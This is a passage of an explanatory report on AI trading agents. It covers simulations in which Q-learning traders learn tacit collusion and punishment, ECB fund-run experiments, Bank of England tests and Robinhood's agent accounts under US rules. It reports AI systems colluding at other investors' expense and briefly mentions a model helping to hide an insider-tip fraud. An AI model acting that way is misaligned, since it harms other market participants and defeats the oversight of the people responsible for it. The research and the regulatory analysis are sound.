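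An informed trader earns the difference between the asset's value and its price, multiplied by the number of units it buys. Its buying pushes the price up towards the value, which reduces the profit per unit for both informed traders. They would therefore earn more if both bought less.

The paper's formulas for the best order sizes show how much a trader can gain by breaking a cartel. Suppose each of two traders earns $100 when they compete. If both cut their orders by a quarter, as a perfect cartel would, each earns $112.50. But if only one cuts its order, the other can raise its own and earn about $127 in that period, leaving the first with about $84. Each trader therefore has a reason not to cooperate, and in a single period they compete. The experiments tested whether programs that met repeatedly would learn to keep their orders small.

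### How Q-learning works

Each informed trader was a program using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a score, called Q, for every action it could take in every situation. The score estimates the total profit that will follow from the action, with later profits counting for less. After each trade, the program updates one entry in the table:

Q_new(s, x) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q_old(s′, x′)]

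- s is the situation in which the program traded: the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value.
- x is the order it placed, from a choice of 15 sizes.
- α is the weight on new experience, 0.01 in the main simulations.
- π is the profit or loss from the trade.
- ρ is the discount on the future, 0.95 here, so that a profit one period away counts for 5% less.
- s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q_old(s′, x′) is the highest score of any order x′ available there.

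For example, a steady profit of 54 a period, about what each trader earned in the main simulations, is worth 54 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 1,080. Suppose a large order has a score of 1,080 and a small order in the same situation has a score of 1,078. The program places the large order, noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way, and it loses 400. If the best score in the next situation is 1,080, the new score for the large order is:

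0.99 × 1,080 + 0.01 × (−400 + 0.95 × 1,080) = 1,075.46

The score has fallen by less than 0.5%, but the small order now ranks higher, so the program will normally choose it the next time this situation comes up.

At first, each program mostly placed random orders to test what they earned, and over time it increasingly picked the order with the top score. The programs were not designed to cooperate, could not communicate and had no information that a rival existed. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times and let each run continue until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

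### Learned punishment

The programs ended up earning well above competitive profits, in one of two ways. In a calm market, with little noise trading and many price-driven investors, their profits rose about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. This put them about 10% above the competitive level, compared with the 12.5% calculated above for a perfect cartel.

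To find out what sustained this arrangement, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more and its rival lost money. In the next period both programs traded aggressively and both did worse. A weaker round of aggressive trading followed before they gradually returned to small orders. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which traders keep their orders small until a suspicious price suggests that someone has traded more, then punish everyone by trading aggressively for a while.

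A second test used false noise orders to move the price. The programs did not react to a disturbance equal to 0.25% of an informed trader's usual order. Disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of about the same strength, as expected if the programs reacted once a disturbance passed a threshold. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit vanished, which is strong evidence that the programs were using the price to respond to each other.

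The programs reached this pattern without reasoning about rivals. During the early random phase, large orders earned good scores. Once both programs used them regularly, profits and scores fell. Occasional experiments then showed that small orders earned more after a moderate price move. Small orders also kept the next price move moderate, so the pattern reinforced itself. After a large price move, aggressive trading still had the better score, so the programs traded aggressively, which served as the punishment.

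### Learned timidity

In a noisy market, an informed trader can learn little from the last price about what the other informed trader did, so punishment cannot work. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively in such a market, the other did not respond. Both still earned more than they would have under competition, because both had become too cautious.

In the worked update above, the program avoids the large order after the unlucky loss, so the low score of 1,075.46 may stay uncorrected for a long time. If the program had instead been equally lucky and earned 508, the score would have risen to 1,084.54. The program would then have kept placing the large order, and ordinary results would have brought the score back towards 1,080. Bad luck therefore distorts the score for longer than good luck does. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the programs wrongly discard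 them more often.

Dou and colleagues call the two routes to collusion "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". If only one program traded cautiously, it would mostly help its rival, but when both do, both gain at the expense of others in the market. In the noisy market, the two programs earned about 54 each, while the price-driven investors lost a total of about 88 and the noise traders about 20. In the calm market, the price-driven investors bore nearly all the losses. Both routes also made prices less informative about the asset's value.

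### How far the result carries to real markets

The simulated market is much more stable than a real one. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down, and the rules and number of competitors never changed in that time. Yang (2025), discussing the study at an IESE Business School workshop, describes its subject as how the programs behave once learning has stabilised. Real firms replace their models and real markets change, possibly long before learning would stabilise.

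The researchers reply that firms already train trading programs in simulated markets, where millions of periods run quickly, before using them with real money. That answers the objection about time, but the two programs in the experiment learned together, whereas rival firms train theirs separately against whatever competitors their own simulators contain. Punishment learned against one rival might fail against another. Timidity should carry over more easily, because it comes from each program's own unlucky losses and doesn't depend on how the rival responds.

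Dou and colleagues also address the objection that Q-learning is primitive. They say that it underlies many stronger methods, and that giving their programs more memory increased the extra profit in the calm market. The main result also held when they changed the learning rates and when the market maker used Q-learning. They still call the study a proof of concept, and want later work to use more advanced programs and markets fitted to real data.

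The main simulations had two informed traders, and when the researchers raised the number to as many as nine, the extra profit generally fell. Small groups are realistic in some parts of the market, because few firms may have the best information about a particular option. But no new traders can enter the model, while in a real market steady extra profits would attract them. In markets with many AI investors, the more pressing worry may be that they all sell at once, which the European Central Bank tested with simulated fund investors.

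There is no sign yet that trading programs have learned to collude when trading real money, and wholesale firms have so far avoided full autonomy. But the Bank of England has warned that collusion could emerge without the human manager intending it or being aware of it, and that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

### Why laws about intent and agreement fit badly

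To prove insider-trading fraud under American law, the SEC must show that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly. A person who trades on a tip is generally liable only if he knew, or should have known, that the source was breaking a duty. In Apollo's scenario, the manager knew nothing about the tip and disapproved of such trades, and a court cannot convict software. The obvious defendant is the trader who passed on the tip, but there might be no such person if the agent had found the merger plan in a misfiled document.

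Courts can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, but it is unsettled whether they would do the same with an AI agent's knowledge. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, so Lynch and colleagues treat it with caution, even though it might look like a confession. In the main run with Marcus, GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud. Spoofing, to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty, raises the same difficulty because it also depends on intent. A program could learn that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable without anyone at the firm having planned it.

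Collusion between trading programs lacks the agreement that cartel law requires. The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to financial markets, but Dou and colleagues point out that enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent. Firms that merely watch prices and adjust to one another do not break this law. Two programs that had learned to punish each other would probably be within the law, and two that only traded cautiously almost certainly would be.

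Brown (2025) uses this to criticise the study in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say that there was no agreement or intent. They instead define collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would under competition, even though each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection is persuasive for the timid programs, which are making a mistake that happens to be profitable. It is weaker for the programs that punish deviation, since a cartel enforces its agreement in much the same way and other investors lose money in either case.

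Regulators can enforce rules about a firm's controls without having to show that anyone meant to cause harm, as they did when they penalised Knight and Citigroup for weak controls. Britain's rules for senior managers can also make a named person answerable for an AI system. Rules about controls suit the insider tip quite well, because a firm can record what an agent read before each trade and block orders in companies about which the firm holds secret information.

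They work less well for collusion, because each firm's program may pass every check while the harm comes from how the programs respond to one another. A regulator with access to several firms' programs could run them together and repeat the researchers' test, forcing one to trade aggressively and watching whether the others retaliate. This test would miss collusion through timid trading, which involves no retaliation. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory or complexity might prevent learned punishment but worsen the bias towards timid trading.

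## AI investors that sell together: the European Central Bank's fund experiment

The timid trading programs in Dou and colleagues' noisy market profited from a mistake they had both learned. In a similar experiment, programs with the same weakness withdrew their money from a sound fund, and all of them ended up worse off. The experiment tested whether AI investors would start a run, in which people withdraw mainly because they expect others to. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work for the research bulletin of the European Central Bank (ECB), and *Ex Machina*, the underlying working paper by the same four economists, sets out the mathematics.

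### The redemption game

Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund, which pools their money and invests it. Thirty active investors each choose, without consulting one another, whether to redeem (hand the share back for cash now) or stay until the investments pay out. The other 20 always stay.

Anyone who redeems gets 1. The fund's assets are hard to sell in a hurry, so it has to sell 1.25 of them to raise that 1, and the extra 0.25 comes out of what is left for the investors who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets:

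2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. The formula gives these payoffs from staying, to compare with the certain 1 from redeeming:

| Strength of the fund (θ) | No one else redeems | 20 others redeem | All 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

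Redeeming is the better choice below 0.5 and staying is the better choice above about 0.76, whatever the others do. Between those values, the better choice depends on how many others redeem. At 0.6, for example, an investor should stay if fewer than 20 others redeem and redeem if more than 20 do. Economic theory therefore allows two outcomes, one in which all 30 stay and one in which all 30 redeem, because in either case no investor would gain by being the only one to act differently. The investors would all be better off if everyone stayed, but redeeming is sensible for an investor who expects the others to redeem.

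### Programs that learned to flee

Anand and colleagues first gave the 30 active places to Q-learning programs, the kind that Dou and colleagues used. Each program kept a score for redeeming and a score for staying at every level of θ, and played 500,000 rounds. All the programs learned to redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and to stay when it was above. At that threshold, staying becomes more profitable for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. Runs on a sound fund happened only when θ was between 0.5 and 0.56.

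The economists then added the risk of default. θ became the probability that the investments pay off, and if they fail, investors who stayed get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change behaviour. But the programs now kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85. Between about 0.76 and 0.85, they redeemed even though staying was the better choice even if everyone else left.

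The way the programs update their scores explains this. After each round, a program moves the score of the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying has an 80% chance of paying 2 and otherwise pays nothing, for an average of 1.6. One default lowers a score of 1.6 to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but such a streak is likely over so many rounds.

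After that the program redeems, and its low score for staying may never recover because, like Dou's timid traders, it seldom tries staying again. The economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A default also lowers the scores of all the programs that stayed at once, and each program that leaves reduces the payoff for the rest.

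The size of the worst loss strongly affected the programs' behavior. When investors got back 0.75 after a default, with the average payoff unchanged, the θ at which the programs began to stay fell by about 0.2, and they no longer left when staying was clearly right. Slower learning delayed their leaving but did not prevent it. Anand and colleagues accept that programs that kept experimenting would value staying more accurately, but they consider endless experimentation unrealistic because training is costly. That seems too pessimistic for a firm that trains its programs in a simulator, where a bad guess uses only computing time.

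### Language models that disagreed

DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 language model that newer ones have since overtaken, then played all 30 investors. Each copy ran separately, with the same instructions and with deliberate randomness turned off. All the copies left weak funds and stayed in strong ones. Default risk barely affected their choices, because they calculated the average payoff instead of learning from losses. They were good at the arithmetic. At a θ of 0.55, an investor should leave if more than 13.3 others do, and the figure in the copies' written reasoning averaged 13.6.

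In the middle range, the copies made different choices. In their written reasoning, those that stayed predicted that the others would stay too. Those that redeemed predicted a rush for safety, treated staying and redeeming as equally likely, or planned for the worst case. The economists attribute the disagreement to tiny numerical differences between runs, which can change the outcome of the reasoning when a problem has no single correct answer. They inferred the models' expectations from the written reasoning, which may not be what drove the choices.

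This disagreement worries the economists because the fund's manager can't tell in advance how much cash to keep ready. A partial withdrawal still does less damage than a full run. If 10 investors leave when θ is 0.6, those who stay get about 1.13, more than the ones who left.

They suggest a remedy: giving each model its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. In theory, every investor should then redeem if its estimate falls below a cut-off, about 0.57 by their formula. The models derived this rule and behaved much as predicted. With θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. The remedy makes withdrawals easier to predict, but it does not prevent runs on funds that are only slightly sound. In the paper's results without default risk, noisier estimates made the Q-learning programs redeem more often but also kept them from all leaving at once. The ECB bulletin simplifies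 this, describing the programs as unresponsive to such estimates.

Fewer models redeemed when the instructions described the same game without mentioning funds or investors. The economists suspect that financial language triggers caution that the model learned in training. If so, a phrase in one broker's standard instructions could push thousands of customers' agents in the same direction.

The DeepSeek investors decided only once, so they could not react to others leaving. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested agents that could. In each of 12 rounds, fifteen language-model depositors saw a bank's finances from the previous round and decided whether to withdraw. The bank could survive if they stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount to pay those who left. Across seven models from six families, the bank failed in 77% of runs, and with four of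 the models it failed every time.

That rate is not a forecast for real banks, because the researchers set up the simulated bank so that it could easily survive or fail, and they ran each model only five times. But it suggests that disagreement is less reassuring when decisions repeat. A few early withdrawals weaken the bank and give the remaining depositors more reason to leave. Failures fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members promised to stay and the simulation enforced the promise. Such promises worked best when many depositors made them early.

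### Shared models, shared data and shared signals

Herding means many investors making the same trade at once, which moves prices further than the news alone would. Regulators worry about this when funds depend on the same AI. Suppose each of 100 funds has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day, and the chance that 30 or more do is about 1 in 40 million. If all 100 follow one model that gives them the same answer, the average is still ten a day, but each day there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell and a 90% chance that none do.

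A much weaker link is enough to cause trouble. If the decisions of any two funds have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number selling, which measures how far it typically strays from ten, is:

√[100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99ρ)]

The standard deviation is 3 funds with no correlation, 9.9 with a correlation of 0.1, and 30 with perfect correlation. Someone comparing two funds might not notice a correlation as small as 0.1. Adding more funds does not solve the problem if the new ones are correlated with the others in the same way.

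Funds' trades can become correlated even if the funds use different models. The models may read the same false headline, learn from the same price history, or respond to the same signal, such as a rise in volatility that leads every risk system to cut its holdings. In its April 2025 paper, the Bank of England listed widely used models and data sets, and a general convergence on similar designs, among the possible causes of herding. It was most concerned about investors who trade with borrowed money. When prices fall, they may have to sell to repay their loans, whatever their models recommend.

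The ECB experiment suggests that the example of 100 identical decisions is a worst case. Thirty copies of one language model, with identical instructions, made different choices when the right answer was unclear. They all withdrew when the fund was plainly weak, as sensible human investors would. The Q-learning programs came much closer to the worst case because, although each learned separately, they all learned from the same defaults.

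### The Bank of England's tests

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee watches for threats to the whole financial system. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in a letter published in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that she said the Bank was already running simulations and working with other central banks on how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding.

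The joint work became *Project Logos* (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS runs the project with the European Central Bank and Germany's central bank. Language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. Fixed-rule funds herd too, so the comparison could help answer the open question of whether language models make herding worse. The researchers also aim to identify what strengthens or weakens herding and to test ways of preventing it.

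In *Agents of change*, delivered on 30 June at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden (2026) went further and raised the possibility of controls like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She presented this as something to explore in the simulations, and did not say who would use such a switch or what would trigger it. She also asked whether an agent's goals could include public policy aims, such as keeping markets stable. She said a person could not realistically approve everything that agents do, so regulators may need new ways to hold firms to account.

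The warnings have become more frequent since then, but Project Logos has not yet published results. In October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports Hall's warning in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

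Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thought this could happen even if every agent worked as intended. But the committee regarded the use of agents in the most important financial functions as limited. In an October survey of British financial firms, 46% said they had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Those figures cover every kind of task, so they are weak evidence of how many agents trade.

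### Could varied agents calm a panic?

AI agents might also make markets steadier. An agent that can work out what a share is worth, and doesn't panic, could buy when others are rushing to sell. The Bank of England accepts part of this case. It says better use of data could help firms avoid positions that would force them to sell in a crisis, and AI could let fund managers tailor portfolios to each client, so fewer investors would hold the same assets.

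The ECB results offer some support. The language models stayed in strong funds despite the default risk that drove the Q-learning programs out, so replacing such programs with language models might prevent some runs. But the investors in that game could only stay or leave, not buy what others were selling, so the experiment can't show whether agents would supply liquidity in a panic. To buy a share it recognises as cheap, an agent also needs spare cash and permission to take more risk, and both tend to be scarce when prices are falling.

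Neither experiment mixed different kinds of investor. Fu and colleagues used one model for all the depositors in each run, and Anand and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work. Anand and colleagues cite earlier research in which a varied group of language-model investors produced price movements like those in real markets, but this offers little reassurance because real markets crash. The case for varied agents is plausible but mostly untested. Researchers could test it fairly easily by repeating the bank experiment with several models among the depositors and adding an investor who can buy the bank's assets.

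### What a market-wide kill switch could break

Unlike a circuit breaker, a switch aimed only at AI would stop some traders while others carried on, which creates problems of its own.

One is hedging, which means holding one position to offset the risk of another. Suppose a dealer's agent buys $100 million of shares from a client and is about to sell $100 million of index futures as a hedge. If the switch stops the agent between the two orders, the dealer holds the shares unhedged, and a further 5% fall in the market costs it about $5 million. Regulators could exempt orders that reduce a firm's risk, but in a falling market the dealer's hedge would add to the selling that the switch is meant to limit.

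The switch could also remove buyers. Suppose that, each minute, faulty agents try to sell 550 shares and other investors try to sell 500. Buyers want 1,000, and dealers' properly working AI systems account for 600 of those. This leaves a surplus of 50 unsold shares. Switching off all the AI would leave 500 shares for sale and buyers for only 400, doubling the surplus to 100. Stopping only the faulty agents would turn the surplus into a shortage, but someone would have to identify them within minutes. Regulators do not yet have the records to do that. Anand and colleagues want them to collect data on which types of AI each firm uses, and Business Quarter notes that financial institutions themselves will need to establish which system started a transaction and on whose behalf.

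Investors who expect a shutdown may also rush to sell before it happens, which economists call the magnet effect. Many assets do not trade on an exchange that could halt trading. At the same Sintra forum, Adrian (2026) warned that fast automated trading could spread to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well.

The ECB bulletin recommends circuit breakers, but the experiment did not include one, and an exchange halt would not have stopped the run because investors were redeeming their shares from the fund itself. A more direct remedy would be to make investors who leave pay the cost of selling. Many real funds do something similar through swing pricing, paying less per share on days of heavy withdrawals. In the game, if each departing investor got 0.80 instead of 1, the fund would need to sell only one unit of assets for each of them, and those who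 stayed would get 2θ however many others left. Investors would then have no reason to leave merely because others might. The Q-learning programs might still redeem, since they had learned to do so from the defaults.

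## Robinhood's trading agents and the rules that bind them

Robinhood's customers can now hand real money to agents that run on a small choice of models, whereas the European Central Bank's investors were simulated. The company's terms make customers responsible for any losses. Most of the rules that apply date from the decade after the 2010 flash crash, when regulators were worried about faulty software at professional firms. These rules are good at stopping absurd orders but offer much less protection against bad decisions.

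### From connected agents to agents in the app

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood launched its first product for trading agents, which let technically minded customers connect an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT to a separate brokerage account. At first, the agents could trade only shares (Robinhood, 2026). Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that options followed soon after and that Robinhood confirmed on 1 July that crypto would be next. Customers can also give an agent a virtual credit card and set a spending limit.

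By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, according to The Information. A Robinhood vice president said that some people seemed to use them mainly for research, while others set different agents against each other to see which did best. The number of accounts had more than doubled by late September, when agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Robinhood's count (2026) includes uses such as looking up a price, although Roberts describes them all as transactions. That is up to 200 uses per account per day, but it is a poor measure of how many trades the agents made.

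On 29 September Robinhood announced agents built into its app, for customers who would not know how to connect one. The customer names the agent, opens an account for it and chooses a model. Roberts saw a demonstration that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Robinhood is paying for Luna, the cheaper OpenAI model, until the end of the year, so many customers will probably choose it. Roberts reported that all customers would have access that week, but Robinhood said in its announcement only that the agents would come "soon" to eligible American customers. A later guide by Finder lists them as an addition to the original product.

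Customers can subscribe to extra data for their agents, such as options prices, satellite images and signals that a stock is going viral on social media. Any text that an agent reads, including news stories and social media posts, can misdirect it. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight.

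### Approvals and spending limits

An agent can trade only with the money in its own account, so a customer who deposits $500 usually risks only $500. However, some complex options and trades made with borrowed money can lose more than the customer invested. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, not just its own.

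Agents in the app ask the customer to approve each trade, but the customer can quickly turn that setting off. A connected agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Customers can also cap how much an agent trades at a time. They get a notification each time a connected agent trades, and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

Approval is the strongest of these protections, but it depends on the customer reading each request. Someone who has approved 50 sensible trades in a row may barely look at the next one. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The customer may also have less information about the trade than the agent has, which is often why she wanted an agent.

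Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools that early connected agents could use. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another places the order. An agent could therefore place an order without simulating it first, unless Robinhood's software requires the simulation. None of the ten tools moves cash out of the account.

A cap on each trade does not limit how often an agent trades. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a version written for employees who tested the product before release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as once a minute. The American stock market is open for 390 minutes a day. Suppose an agent with $30,000 buys a share one minute and sells it the next, all day long, and each purchase and sale together cost 0.05% through the gap between buying and selling prices. After 195 such pairs, the account has lost:

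1 − (1 − 0.0005)^195 ≈ 9.3%

That is about $2,800 in one day, even if the share price never changes. Every order could be within the customer's cap.

Under the same test agreement, pausing an automated task or disabling the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received, so these controls were weaker than a kill switch. The terms for customers may differ, but anyone stopping an agent would be wise to check for open orders.

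### The bot that gave away its holdings

On 22 February 2026, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent everything it had. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) traces the story to the bot's own post on X and gives the value, by the bot's account, as about $250,000. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

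The post is a first-hand account, but it is better evidence that the transfer happened than of why it happened. Finder treats the case as an example of an AI system misreading a plain-language instruction. That may be right, but a language model's explanation of its own mistake can be wrong, and a faulty calculation or a bug in the software that sent the money could have produced the same outcome. The dollar figure is based on the quoted price of crypto holdings, and an owner can't always sell at that price.

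Whatever the cause, a $100 cap on each transfer, enforced by ordinary code, would have limited the loss on that tip to $100. The instruction "Make no mistakes" could not work in the same way, because it relied on the same model that might make the mistake.

The bot was not a Robinhood agent and had no brokerage account. A similar mistake in a Robinhood account would normally lose less money, because the customer gets something in return for a trade. A customer whose agent mistakenly buys $250,000 of a large company's shares can sell them, and would lose the trading costs and any fall in the price before the sale. Options are riskier because they can lose all their value within days.

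### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says that customers "assume all risk" for orders their agent places and must monitor the agent. It also says that Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit third-party agents.

That last statement is reasonable for an agent the customer brings from elsewhere, but less so for the agents in the app, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, builds the tools and runs the service around them. The employee agreement described the arrangement more precisely, as Robinhood's own product powered by another company's model. It still made the user responsible for every trade, including manipulative trading the user had not intended.

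Robinhood's competitors have similar terms. Finder compared the public disclosures of several platforms and found that all of them leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer:

| Product | The customer's responsibility | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, connected agents | All risk on the agent's trades | Separate account, notification of each trade, disconnect button |
| Public, Agents | Whether the strategy is suitable and the instructions are correct | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
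| SoFi, Composer | The final decision on every trade | Customer sets the rules and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | All trading activity | Separate account, caps on capital and trade size |

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or a trade the customer never wanted.

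Robinhood keeps a record of what the customer asked for and what the agent did, and its support staff can compare the two. This would help a customer prove that she asked for 20 shares and the agent bought 2,000. But under Robinhood's terms, customers accept the risk that the agent will misinterpret their instructions, so she might not get her money back even if she proved the error.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that makes a customer waive compliance with the Act or the rules made under it, so a broker cannot use its terms to escape them. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) says that Robinhood's disclosures do not settle the harder regulatory questions. A customer seeking compensation, usually in arbitration, would still have to identify a duty that the broker had broken, and a poor trade is not enough by itself.

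### Thirteen questions for the SEC

Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives raised many of these issues with the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, in a letter dated 23 June. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether using an outside agent reduces any of a broker's duties to its customer, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required caps on funding or order size, and whether it had studied the risk that agents trained on similar data would trade alike. Finally, they asked whether Congress needed to change the law.

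The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. The SEC does not appear to have published any.

They also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest, which it withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, conflicts in which their technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. The same concern applies to trading agents, because Robinhood earns more when its customers trade more, and developers earn more when agents use their models more. There is no evidence that either has designed agents to trade too much, but customers would find it hard to tell if they had.

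### The market access rule

The main American safeguard against runaway orders is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. Retail brokers often pass orders to a wholesale trading firm instead, which must run the rule's required checks if it sends the orders on to an exchange.

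The broker must set a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and reject any order that would exceed either. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size, whether judged individually or over a short period. Other controls block customers from trading securities they are not allowed to trade and keep unauthorised people out of the system. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade.

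The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", apart from a narrow exception for customers that are themselves brokers. This is the most valuable part of the rule when an agent is trading, because neither the customer nor the company that made the model can raise the limits.

Every year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Having to sign gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions, but the certification is unreliable if the review is poor. Knight Capital's chief executive had signed a certificate a few months before the firm's accident in 2012.

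The rule would easily stop an agent that tried to sell a billion dollars of shares from a small account, but a smaller mistake is harder to catch. Suppose a customer asks for $200 of a stock that trades at $500 a share, and the agent orders 200 shares, which cost $100,000. If the account holds $5,000, the broker rejects the order. If the account holds $120,000, the order goes through, because the account can cover it, the price is correct, and the order is not unusually large for a big company's stock.

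The broker sets its limits to protect itself and the market, so an order well below those limits can still be disastrous for one household. The customer's own cap would catch this mistake if she had set it at, say, $1,000. The market access rule doesn't require brokers to make such a cap compulsory, but they could do so and base it on the size of the account, so that an agent needed approval for any order above 10% of the balance.

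### FINRA's supervision duties

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its business and staff. The firm must have written procedures, name the people responsible for each part of the business and review its trading. FINRA also requires the broker's staff who are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to pass an examination and register. That requirement applies only to people who work for brokers, so it doesn't cover an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, or a customer who writes a strategy in two sentences of English.

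FINRA has applied these rules to AI without adding new ones. Its annual oversight report in December 2025 discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), and reminded firms that they remain responsible for compliance when they use AI. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) summarises further observations that FINRA published on 27 January 2026. FINRA warned that agents may act beyond their intended authority and may be hard to supervise because they lack human judgement. Its list of agent types includes agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) repeats that the existing rules apply whatever the technology, and creates no new requirements.

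Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* concludes that a firm can't defend itself by blaming the AI. If a broker uses a model to supervise trading, FINRA expects the broker's procedures to cover the model's accuracy, reliability and results. FINRA's newest oversight report, for 2027, also covers AI agents. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that the regulator wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI.

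These rules work well when a broker's own agent trades for clients, because the firm has to supervise it much as it would an employee. An agent that a customer connects to their account is more like the customer, and brokers have never had to supervise their customers' judgement. They must still watch customers' orders for manipulation and other misconduct, whether a person or an agent placed them.

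### Advice, or the customer's own decision?

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, requires a broker that recommends a trade or strategy to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest. This is the strongest protection against unsuitable trades, but it doesn't cover trades that customers choose on their own.

Suppose a retired customer with $40,000 tells an agent to earn her a steady income. The agent sells put options, collecting $600 in return for a promise to buy 400 shares at $95 each if the options' buyer chooses to sell. The shares now trade at $100, and her account can cover the $38,000 purchase. If the price stays above $95 that month, she earns $600. If it falls to $60, she still has to buy at $95 and is down $13,400, about a third of her savings, even after counting the $600.

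Every order in this example is lawful and of ordinary size, so the market access rule does not affect it. Before an account can trade options, American brokers must ask about the customer's finances and experience and approve the account. But this check happens once, at the start, and the customer's answers may have described her own plans rather than the strategy an agent would later choose.

According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that following one is like asking the internet or a friend. This position has some merit, because the customer picks a model made by another company, describes the goal and can insist on approving each trade. If brokers had to vouch for every order a customer's software produced, they would probably ban such software.

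The comparison with a friend is convincing for a connected agent and much less so for one in the app. A friend cannot place the trade and does not work through tools that the broker built. To decide whether a broker has made a recommendation, the SEC considers whether a message amounts to a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the individual. An agent that studies a customer's portfolio, proposes a particular option and offers a button to approve it seems to meet both tests. An agent that carries out the instruction "Buy $200 of Ford stock" plainly does not, because the customer has made the decision.

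An agent that trades without approval is more like a broker's employee with discretion over a client's account. FINRA allows such discretion only with the customer's written permission, and the firm must then review the account frequently for trading that is excessive given the customer's resources. An employee who bought and sold the same share 195 times in a day would probably fail that review, but an agent that did the same in a self-directed account might not be reviewed.

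### What European rules would add

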